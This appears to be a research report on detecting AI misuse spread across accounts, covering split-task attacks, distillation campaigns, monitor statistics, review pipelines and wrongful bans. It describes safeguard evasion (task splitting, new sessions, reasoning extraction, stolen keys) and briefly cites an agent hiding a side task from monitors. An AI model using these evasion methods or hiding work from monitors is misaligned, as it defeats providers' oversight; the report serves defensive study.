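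The training uses harmless requests only as examples to move other embeddings away from. If it also pulled harmless requests into tight groups, innocent users who discuss related subjects could end up in a cluster that looks like an attack. As a further safeguard, an untrained copy of the embedding model checks whether a new request nearly repeats an earlier one. If so, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the request's trained embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request, without using a language model to read either.

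TwinGate caught 77 percent of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at piece 2.65, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring two close earlier requests instead of one lowered recall to 73 percent, and requiring three lowered it to 51 percent. The test tasks were new to the system, but they came from the same public collections as the training tasks, and the same three models had split them. Sun and colleagues also used those models to split the harmless tasks, so TwinGate could not have succeeded just by recognising the models' style.

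### Innocent users who ask for the same pieces

Nobody appears to have repeated Brown and colleagues' experiment with the same monitor and attacks, but a related problem offers some support. Pramod and colleagues cite Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, while one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

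*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and its results are much less encouraging. The researchers adapted the clustering monitor and seven other defences, including TwinGate, which has the same lead author as this paper. They used 91 harmful programming tasks that models refuse when asked for them in full. The tasks require 365 functions, and the researchers generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic.

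The adapted clustering monitor separated requests for the 365 functions from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.97. But when the researchers compared the attacker's requests with innocent requests for the same functions, and removed a stock phrase that had made the innocent ones identifiable, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, the monitor stopped no attacks. TwinGate also stopped none, and the best defence that stayed within both limits let through 98 percent of attacks.

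Even a better judge could not always tell whether related requests from several accounts come from one person. Suppose three accounts each ask for one function, and the three functions together make a harmful program. One person might control all three accounts, or they might belong to three strangers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, no monitor that relies on those records can tell them apart.

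Sun and colleagues also calculate the cost of protection when nothing distinguishes the attacker's request for a function from anyone else's. For an attacker who makes one attempt at a single task, the lowest possible success rate is

1 − B / D,

or zero if B exceeds D. B is the expected number of innocent requests that the provider is willing to block, and D is the number of innocent requests for the least popular function in the task. If ten innocent users want that function, a provider can stop the attack for certain by refusing all of them along with the attacker. If it will tolerate only one wrongful block on average, the attacker still succeeds 90 percent of the time.

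These findings are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues because the tests measured different things. Brown and colleagues had to distinguish hacking exercises from mostly ordinary work, and the AUC of 0.97 suggests that this part is feasible. The adaptation was also weaker than the original. Its judge had only 2 billion parameters and received at most 400 characters of each request, without the agent's answers or actions. It gave nearly every request for the 365 functions the same score, so the AUC of 0.50 is weak evidence of what a stronger judge could do with fuller records.

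The 1 percent limit on matched requests is also stricter than it sounds. An idealised monitor that knew which function each request provided, and pooled all accounts, could stop every attack by blocking 22 percent of the matched requests. If one harmless request in a thousand asks for such a function, this would block about 0.02 percent of all harmless requests. Some providers might accept this, although the blocks would almost entirely affect people with a legitimate need for those functions. It is therefore crucial to know how many such people there are for each kind of dangerous task, and only providers have the data to estimate this.

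### When the requests themselves are not suspicious

Clustering by meaning should work best on repeated requests, such as those used to copy a model in bulk. But these prompts are often harmless maths or coding questions, with no suspicion scores to add up, so detectors have to identify the campaign from the pattern of requests alone.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested a method of this kind on real ChatGPT conversations. It summarises the subjects each account asked about in a week, compares them with the previous month's traffic, and looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal in the same direction. Khilar inserted 50 colluding accounts into each week's records. In 17 weeks set aside for the final test, the method caught 86 to 100 percent of campaigns that used prompts from standard training datasets, with false alarms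 in about 2 percent of cases. When the colluding accounts also sent ordinary prompts, the best version caught 50 to 96 percent of campaigns.

However, the colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in the test. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector with both useful recall and an acceptable false-alarm rate. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05 percent. Fraudar, a graph method for finding groups of fake reviewers and followers, caught at most 1 percent of the campaigns even at the higher concentrations. This result is direct evidence against assuming such methods will work on the content of AI traffic without substantial changes.

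Ordinary customers limit how well this detection can work, because their requests form groups too. In Khilar's simulation, innocent customers running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts triggered the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign at most α / π of the time. For example, if the detector raises false alarms in 1 percent of weeks and such a group appears in 20 percent, it can catch the campaign at most 5 percent of the time.

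Grouping requests by meaning was far more useful for extending a group the provider had already found by other means. Starting from 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, the method identified 96 to 100 percent of the full set, although Khilar chose the thresholds using the test data and gave the method the campaign's size.

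## What providers have caught and what they missed

Khilar's simulated campaigns each used 50 accounts. Some of the distillation campaigns that AI companies disclosed in 2026 used thousands of accounts, and the companies named the laboratories they held responsible. These cases are valuable because they come from real traffic, but the companies chose which ones to publish and how much evidence to reveal.

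### How many requests each account sent

In February, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts in the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, or roughly 670 per account. But Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million of those exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 per account.

Anthropic told two US senators in a 10 June letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that they used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures for Alibaba and also described campaigns by other Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Xiaomi.

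OpenAI published a very different case on 30 September. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted one pattern on 24 and 25 July.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 24,000 | 16 million | Not given | 670 | Unknown |
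| Alibaba, June count | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its customers' requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

Most of the companies' figures are rounded or minimums, so the averages are approximate. The Zhipu row also assumes that the 273 accounts sent all the requests that Anthropic counted over ten days.

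If a provider investigated every account that sent more than 500 requests in total, it would flag the average account in the February campaigns but miss the average user in OpenAI's case, who sent four. Lowering the limit to three would flag those users, along with almost everyone else who uses the service.

A daily limit might miss even some of the large campaigns. If the limit were 100 requests per account, only Zhipu's accounts and, at their peak, Alibaba's would exceed it on average. An honest programmer with a busy coding agent might exceed it too. Some accounts in the other campaigns were presumably far more active than average, so a limit could still expose part of a network.

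Limits also make large campaigns harder, because an operator who sends fewer requests from each account needs more accounts. At OpenAI's July rate of four requests per account, the 16 million exchanges in the February report would have required four million accounts. A smaller campaign can stay under the limit more easily. Google has reported one that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. At the same rate, that campaign would need about 25,000 accounts, roughly as many as Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign.

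### What the prompts revealed

The users in OpenAI's case were trying to obtain the model's hidden reasoning, which the model produces while working through a problem and OpenAI withholds from the final answer. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to write it out in another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the users did not break the encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

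Such a request is suspicious even from a single account, because ordinary customers have little reason to make it. It is also rare, so a provider that knows the pattern can search for it without mapping links between accounts. The data-analyst prompt from the February campaigns, by contrast, became suspicious only when it was repeated.

A shared pattern doesn't identify who ran the accounts. Johnson reports that OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August, and Anthropic found both Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar technique on Claude. The 15,000 suspicious users that OpenAI had counted by 28 July may therefore include separate groups using the same technique. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, so future campaigns may not leave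 the same trace.

Alibaba's operators left a more ordinary trace. Their software added a fixed prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. A coordination network can detect this kind of repeated template well.

Other distillers sent less repetitive requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. They were doing unrelated work, and one was an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company, so grouping the requests by meaning would probably reveal little. The volume, about six requests per account per day, was also unremarkable.

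Distillation therefore doesn't always produce a campaign of repeated requests. Moonshot's extraction of hidden reasoning from the saved exchanges was repetitive, and might have been easier to notice than the forwarding. Anthropic does not say which signal exposed the forwarding. In general, it looks for metadata and irregular activity that link accounts to a proxy network, then tries to trace the network to an organisation so it can ban the accounts together.

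Timing was another clue in the MiniMax campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone would be weak evidence, since honest customers also switch to new models, but Anthropic also matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans. That comparison helped identify the company, though it may not have helped find the accounts.

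### How long the campaigns lasted

OpenAI disrupted the activity in its case on 28 July, 27 days after the earliest activity and three days after the two-day surge. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on 1 July. OpenAI dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but investigators may have found it in the records later. It is therefore unclear how much time passed between the first alarm and the bans.

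Alibaba's campaign continued after Anthropic wrote to the senators. The September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, a period that overlaps with the one covered by the June count of 28.8 million. Growth could explain the difference. If the June count was complete, the campaign would have needed about 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach the later total, and it peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it missed in its first count. At one point Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool.

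A ban cannot recover the data an operator has already collected. Anthropic says it found significant gains from distillation in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. It also says Alibaba used the data in three versions of its Qwen models. If so, a campaign can succeed even if the provider eventually catches it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still produced over 13 million exchanges.

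The best time to intervene may be while the operators are still experimenting. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign around the techniques that worked. Anthropic rejected most of the tests. Linking the rejected requests might have given early warning of the larger campaign, but an operator who needed only a few successful answers could have gotten them during the tests.

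Stolen credentials can also delay detection for a long time, because the activity appears under an innocent customer's name. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker's software alternated between keys and mixed its traffic with the owners' traffic. A search for new accounts would have missed this activity, and an investigator who linked all the requests on one key would have combined the hacker's requests with the owner's.

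### Several accounts, one operator

Anthropic also connected accounts in smaller operations, using different kinds of evidence. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A custom program requested content in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The person generated at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which would be three or four batches per account if the accounts shared the work equally. Anthropic lists the program and its output format among the indicators of the operation, and both remain useful even when each account does very little.

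In a Chinese operation that produced briefings on dissidents, Anthropic linked a second group of accounts to the same operator through shared infrastructure, but did not specify what the accounts shared. In a separate investigation of Chinese surveillance, two of three cases involved the same commercial VPN exit, a server through which a VPN sends its customers' traffic. This is weaker evidence of a link because unrelated customers can use the same exit.

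The most relevant example of a divided task is a set of 16 accounts that Anthropic attributed to two units working with Iranian security agencies. One unit built a web interface for a surveillance system called Arman and analysed social media posts. The other wrote tools to identify people online, including a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility. The units shared no code or personnel, but both produced software for Arman.

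So a system's name can connect accounts whose requests otherwise differ, much as a target address might connect the pieces of an intrusion. Anthropic doesn't say whether investigators first linked the accounts through the name or used it to help explain a link they already knew about. The units also followed separate plans, so this was not quite one task divided among 16 accounts.

Some operations leave even fewer technical links. Anthropic found no shared account infrastructure or visible signs of coordination in an influence operation that it connected to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The people involved used the same AI agent platform and had the same operating instructions in their workspaces. They repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and referred to the group's leaders. At least four worked for official media outlets of the group's political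 wing. Linking accounts by cards and addresses would not have revealed these connections, but someone reading the conversations could find them.

Linking accounts does not always uncover more of the harmful work. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. Pooling the requests from all nine would have added a lot of harmless material to the evidence from one account.

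OpenAI has used activity outside its own service to link operations. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a campaign called "Tech and Tariffs", in which a ChatGPT account wrote a post about alleged hacking by US intelligence agencies. X accounts from another cluster reposted it. On another occasion, accounts from both clusters quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked the other accounts that had quoted that post, and all of them appeared inauthentic.

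This is close to the method Pacheco and colleagues used on Twitter, and it worked because the operators had to publish their material. OpenAI could examine public reposts to learn about accounts that its private records did not connect. An operator who uses several accounts to write parts of a program and runs the result privately leaves no such public activity.

### Real tasks split into harmless pieces

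Anthropic also disclosed operations that hid a harmful project by splitting it into smaller requests. An Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations to build malicious software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the projects into ordinary web-development requests and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

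This supports the experimental finding that models refuse split tasks less often, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces. It also doesn't say which account worked on which piece or how it connected the 16 organisations, so it is unclear whether a monitor that kept a separate history for each account would have been enough.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It had one Claude instance write code, another do research and a third review the code, and it spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but the group still test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

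Anthropic eventually found the operation through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. By then, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. This would still count as a success in campaign recall.

A buyer in Russia used Claude to look up suppliers, request prices and prepare tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such procurement is particularly hard to detect because each request seems mundane. In this case, though, a single account contained the whole effort, including briefings that openly described it as a way around European trade controls.

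Sometimes no provider has the complete record. The studio behind a network of fake dating apps used Claude for its invented personas, another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model to create pictures. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million Claude messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving people into paying.

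### What criminals' own logs show

Providers report mainly on campaigns they caught. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study based instead on prompt logs that criminals had left on machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the criminals had exposed these files online by accident.

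Talos found that the models' safeguards offered little protection. Many people got help just by claiming they had permission to do the work. Others split risky actions across sessions and files, which Talos describes as an effective way to bypass the safeguards. Axios reports that some hackers opened a new session halfway through a task, so a monitor that reads one session at a time would not have the earlier evidence when checking the new one.

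In one operation, the attackers' platform gave agents neutrally worded requests that concealed the purpose of the whole job. The 2025 espionage group had given its agents similarly narrow tasks. Talos provides some independent evidence that real attackers divide work this way. Earlier evidence came mostly from providers and laboratory tests.

The logs also show why a late refusal may achieve little. A person building tools to overwhelm websites with traffic first described the project as a test of home equipment. The model began to object as the requests made the purpose clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tools. In another case, the user switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored one and completed the task.

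Providers may have caught some of the misuse in these logs, since a log shows the model's answers but not whether the provider silently flagged the account or banned it a week later. Talos found that splitting often worked, but the study gives no success rate. It describes splits across sessions and files rather than accounts, so the logs provide little evidence about how often criminals divide one task among several accounts.

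The available evidence also varies by case. One French-speaking hacker used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 hosts and collected passwords, source code and other data from 54 of them. Talos recovered the hacker's instruction files, software and results, but no conversations. This material shows what the hacker built, but not how the requests looked to the provider.

### What disclosed cases leave out

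The Talos study covers criminals who carelessly exposed their own records, and the providers' reports cover those conspicuous enough to get caught, so both probably miss more careful operators. A study of the techniques used by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 has the same problem despite its size, because it includes only accounts that automated safeguards or investigators had already found.

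Campaigns that are easier to detect are also overrepresented among known cases. Suppose a provider faces 100 repeated-request campaigns and 100 divided-task campaigns, and catches 80 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Repeated-request campaigns would make up 89 percent of those caught but only half of the total. The prominence of distillation in public reports is therefore weak evidence that divided tasks are rare.

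Companies choose which of the campaigns they catch to make public. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Cases selected this way can show that an attack is possible or that a certain kind of evidence once helped detect a campaign, but they can't provide a detection rate because nobody outside the company knows how many campaigns investigators examined and how many they missed.

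Outsiders also have trouble checking who was responsible. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic has described more of its methods, but not the underlying records. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) was careful to describe the 16 million exchanges in the February report as ones Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations by the US government in September, saying they lacked a factual and legal basis.

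The accounts may have been related even though their attribution is disputed. A shared extraction prompt can be good evidence that thousands of accounts used the same technique, even if the evidence about who was behind them is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both named Moonshot for similar activity, which offers some support for the attribution, but the companies exchange information about such attacks, so their conclusions may not be independent. Anthropic also used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which gives readers another reason to want evidence they can examine.

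Outside tips give a rough estimate of what providers miss. Tips led to the investigation of two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, one from researchers who study the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. The report leaves out tips about accounts that Anthropic had already caught, so two in nine is not the rate at which Anthropic misses campaigns.

A fairer test would take campaigns that outsiders had found independently and count how many the provider already knew about. If it knew about 12 out of 20, its recall on campaigns of that kind would be around 60 percent. Public influence operations would be the easiest to test, but the result might not apply to private work such as hacking. The logs that Talos recovered could help there if providers matched them to their own records and published how many of the sessions their monitors had flagged, and when.

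## Setting thresholds, reviewing clusters and acting on them

A monitor can catch most campaigns and still produce far more false flags than correct ones. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 65.8 percent of simulated campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47 percent. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its monitor wrongly flags harmless conversations at the same rate, it produces about 14,700 false flags a day. If it also flags 66 of the harmful conversations, only 0.45 percent of its flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 300 people working full time.

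The million conversations and the 100 harmful ones are assumptions for illustration. The 66 is also a simplification, because the published recall is measured by campaign, not by conversation. If the 100 harmful conversations belonged to ten campaigns, the monitor could catch seven campaigns by flagging one conversation from each, and about one flag in 2,100 would be correct.

For half the flags to be correct, false flags would have to fall about 220-fold, from 14,700 to 66 a day, with no loss of recall. At that rate, the monitor would wrongly flag about one in 15,000 harmless conversations.

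### Why good test results can mislead

If a share π of conversations is harmful, and a monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, its precision (the share of flags that are right) is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Most tests use a far larger π than a provider would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that behave abnormally or follow an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one. AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

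Even tests that try to be realistic may assume a much higher rate of misuse than a provider faces. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that 60 percent of a language-model judge's alerts about rogue agents would be right if 8.1 percent of cases were rogue. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.17 percent of alerts would be right at the same recall and false-positive rate.

Such tests can still help a provider choose between monitors. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for finding invented citations, notes that the tool with the higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the higher precision at any base rate. If 2 percent of citations were invented, 4 percent of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Two models that flagged more citations caught at least 89 percent of the invented ones, more than GPT-5.1 did, but fewer than 3 percent of their flags would be correct.

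### Combining independent evidence

Recall divided by the false-positive rate is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing some evidence if a conversation is harmful divided by the probability of seeing it if the conversation is harmless. To combine independent pieces of evidence, an investigator multiplies the initial odds of misuse by the likelihood ratio for each piece.

In the example above, the starting odds are about 1 to 10,000. The table adds two traces to the monitor's flag. The percentages for the traces are invented.

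| Evidence | Probability if harmful | Probability if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Odds of misuse so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor flags the conversation | 66% | 1.47% | 45 | 1 to 220 |
| The account shares a payment card with a banned account | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 0.9 to 1 |
| It also shares a network address with that account | 40% | 2% | 20 | 18 to 1 |

Odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95 percent. But the last step is probably wrong, because people who share a card often share an office or a home. Suppose that half of the innocent accounts that share the card also share the address, compared with 80 percent of the harmful ones. The address then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, given the card. That makes the odds 1.44 to 1, a probability of 59 percent, and a provider that banned every such account would be wrong about two times in five.

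Evidence can also lower the odds of misuse. Proof that a customer has a contract to test the target's security is much more common among honest testers than among intruders, so its likelihood ratio is below 1.

### What each stage of review should demand

Reading everything carefully would take too long, so a provider can run a quick, lenient check first and save slower checks for what remains. The example below uses invented pass rates to show how four stages might narrow down the million conversations.

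| Stage | Harmless conversations it passes on | Harmful conversations it passes on | Share that is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic score | 50,000 | 90 | 0.18% |
| Cluster score | 2,500 | 72 | 2.8% |
| Language-model review | 100 | 61 | 38% |
| Human investigator | 5 | 55 | 92% |

The investigators receive 161 cases a day, which a team of 20 could handle at an hour each. Recall falls, however, because every stage misses some harmful conversations. These estimates are also optimistic, because the harmless conversations that pass one stage are those that most resemble attacks. If the language model passed on a fifth of the harmless conversations it received instead of a twenty-fifth, the investigators would get 561 cases, of which only 11 percent would be harmful.

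The 1.47 percent false-positive rate in the first example is for a monitor that already includes the first three stages, so investigators would have to review all 14,700 false flags unless the provider made those stages stricter.

The automatic score needs only to justify storing an excerpt for later. It should not by itself lead to action against a customer unless the request is extremely dangerous.

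A cluster should trigger a review only if it contains several moderately suspicious requests. Brown and colleagues add up the k highest scores in the cluster and require the sum to pass a threshold. They also require k earlier excerpts that each reach a minimum score. If k were 3, the threshold 1.1 and the minimum 0.3, three scores of 0.4 would qualify, but scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would not, although they have the same total. A provider should also require that the excerpts come from different accounts, because one persistent customer could otherwise supply them all.

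Brown and colleagues set a reasonable standard for the language-model review, which looks for a concrete attack step or several sessions that together form an attack. They also tell their judge to treat suspicion scores "as hints, not proof". This is sensible because the judge received the case because of those scores, so relying on them would count the same evidence twice. The judge sees mainly the most suspicious excerpts, which could make one unusual hour look typical of a customer's work. It might make fewer mistakes if it also read a random sample of the customer's other requests.

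Providers should test the reviewing model at the strict threshold they plan to use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting models reason before answering raised their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text, but lowered their recall at thresholds that allowed very few false positives.

Some evidence from a working service suggests that better review can remove most false flags. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses language models as judges to look for failures in its products' output. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that precision rose from 0.6 to 49 percent after the company chose a suitable judge for each check, relaxed the grading instructions and required all repeated runs of a judge to agree. This raised the odds that a flag was right about 160-fold, not far short of the 220-fold improvement in the first example. The checks still caught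 all the failures in a set of artificial, egregious cases. But the pieces of a divided task are rarely egregious, and a unanimity rule could easily dismiss them.

Human investigators should look for evidence that the earlier stages did not use, such as payment records, and for innocent explanations of the group. They should also record what connects each account to the group. Otherwise one doubtful link can add dozens of accounts that nobody has examined.

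Each stage also takes time, during which the operator can keep working. OpenAI has built a staged system to watch for dangerous behaviour by its own models. Classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, and OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). A monitor for customers' misuse could have a similar target and block the riskiest actions until someone has reviewed the case.

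### Innocent groups that look coordinated

Investigators will keep meeting certain kinds of innocent group, and can prepare checks for them.

| Group | Why it looks coordinated | What would help clear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A class with one assignment | Same questions and files, same deadline | Each student attempts the whole assignment, and no account uses another's results |
| A firm whose staff connect through one gateway | Same card, address and working hours | The firm confirms its staff accounts, and their work fits its business |
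| Entrants in a security competition | Same files and attack techniques, same weekend | The files match those the organisers published, and the targets are practice machines |
| Users of a shared prompt template | Identical wording on many accounts | The template comes from a known app, and people use it for unrelated subjects |

No single check is conclusive, since an intruder can also enter a competition. Each one changes the odds, like the other evidence.

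The results depend heavily on which uses a provider forbids. Brown and colleagues told their monitor to treat the entrants' competition exercises as forbidden, but they say this does not mean a provider should refuse them. At a provider that allows such exercises, every attack their monitor caught would count as a false positive.

The number of look-alikes, harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks, can change precision as much as the monitor's design. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of look-alikes among harmless sessions, one detector's precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent at the same attack rate. A provider should therefore expect precision to drop when look-alikes are more common, such as during exam season or on the weekend of a large competition.

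EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that, from 20 November, services need OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to its models. OpenAI's investigators can recognise some legitimate gateways by checking a cluster against the list of approved services. The list won't include every legitimate service, because an app that only uses a model within its own features does not need this approval.

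### Choosing a response by the cost of a mistake

A provider can act before it is certain that a customer is guilty. Let B be the harm that a response prevents if the customer is guilty, and C the harm it does if the customer is innocent. Responding makes sense if the probability of guilt is higher than C / (B + C). If slowing down an innocent customer does a tenth as much harm as slowing down a guilty one prevents, the probability needs to be above about 9 percent. If a mistaken ban does four times as much harm as a correct one prevents, it needs to be above 80 percent.

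| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Effect on a campaign | Evidence to require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Staff may read private conversations | None until the provider acts | A cluster that stands out from similar traffic |
| Slow down | Delays | Less work per account each day | A plausible attack, according to the language-model review |
| Ask for verification | Effort and loss of privacy | The operator needs a credible identity for each account | Several independent signals |
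| Restrict a capability | Some legitimate work becomes impossible | May stop the most harmful step | A concrete harmful step |
| Ban one account | Loss of the service and perhaps of stored work | Little, if the operator has others | An investigator's finding about that account |
| Ban a network | The same loss for many people at once | May end the campaign, at least for a while | Strong evidence for the links and for each account |

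For a very dangerous request, such as help with a pathogen, B is so large that even a small probability of guilt can justify refusing it. The same probability doesn't justify banning the customer, because the refusal already prevents most of the harm. The stage of the task also matters. The harm window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful, and the provider may then have only minutes to block the next step.

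A provider that bans a whole network, as OpenAI did in its July distillation case, can ban many innocent customers at once. If each of 300 accounts has a 95 percent probability of belonging to the campaign, the provider should expect to ban 15 innocent customers. If the trace linking the accounts is wrong, all 300 may be innocent. A provider can reduce the damage by banning only the accounts with direct evidence against them and asking the rest for verification.

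OpenAI introduced a graded system in November 2026 for people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a first violation brings a warning, the removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, then to account closure or a report to the authorities. This suits people who act alone and might stop after a warning. In a campaign, the operator learns from a warning which account the provider has noticed, and can switch to a new account with no recorded violations. The provider would need to count violations across all linked accounts.

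### Wrongful bans and appeals

The best-documented wrongful suspensions by an AI provider happened on 5 June 2026. OpenAI said in status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that the incident lasted 2 hours 42 minutes and that OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners. Some customers may have waited longer, because OpenAI first declared the incident over and only announced three hours later that it had restored access. The updates do not give the number of customers affected or the cause, which may have been unrelated to misuse detection.

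Appeals do not always correct such errors quickly. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had deactivated accounts. OpenAI support confirmed in a reply that the company had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

Other customers describe bans that resemble the false positives expected from campaign detection, though nobody outside the companies can check their stories:

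- A cybersecurity recruiter lost an account for "Cyber Abuse" and blamed the CVs they had pasted in from candidates for jobs that involve authorised hacking, according to *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*.
- A developer on Google's forum suspected that a local proxy and frequent changes of network address had triggered a restriction, in *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*.
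- Another Google customer, in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, thought the company had mistaken many simultaneous sessions for a bot.
- The owner of a small bot lost both an API account and a personal ChatGPT account, and received a rejection within seconds of appealing, according to *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*.

These customers are guessing about the cause, and people who broke the rules have a reason to claim innocence. Even an honest customer can be mistaken. *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* quotes OpenAI's admission about suspended accounts, but that wording matches the updates of 5 June. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes the 25 June incident as a problem with subscriptions.

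An answer within seconds suggests that no person reviewed the appeal. If an automated system applies the same classifier to the same conversations, it will probably repeat the original mistake, so the appeal adds almost no independent evidence. A useful appeal needs a different reviewer and a chance for the customer to supply new information, such as a job description or a course timetable. The customer also needs to know roughly what they are responding to. For example, the message "We linked your account to others through a payment method" would let an innocent person explain that they used a shared company card, without revealing exactly how the detector works.

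Reviewers also need enough time to handle appeals. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives banned customers an appeal form but says replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and a large volume of email. Mistakenly banning a network would produce hundreds of appeals at once, so a provider should have reviewers available before it bans a large one.

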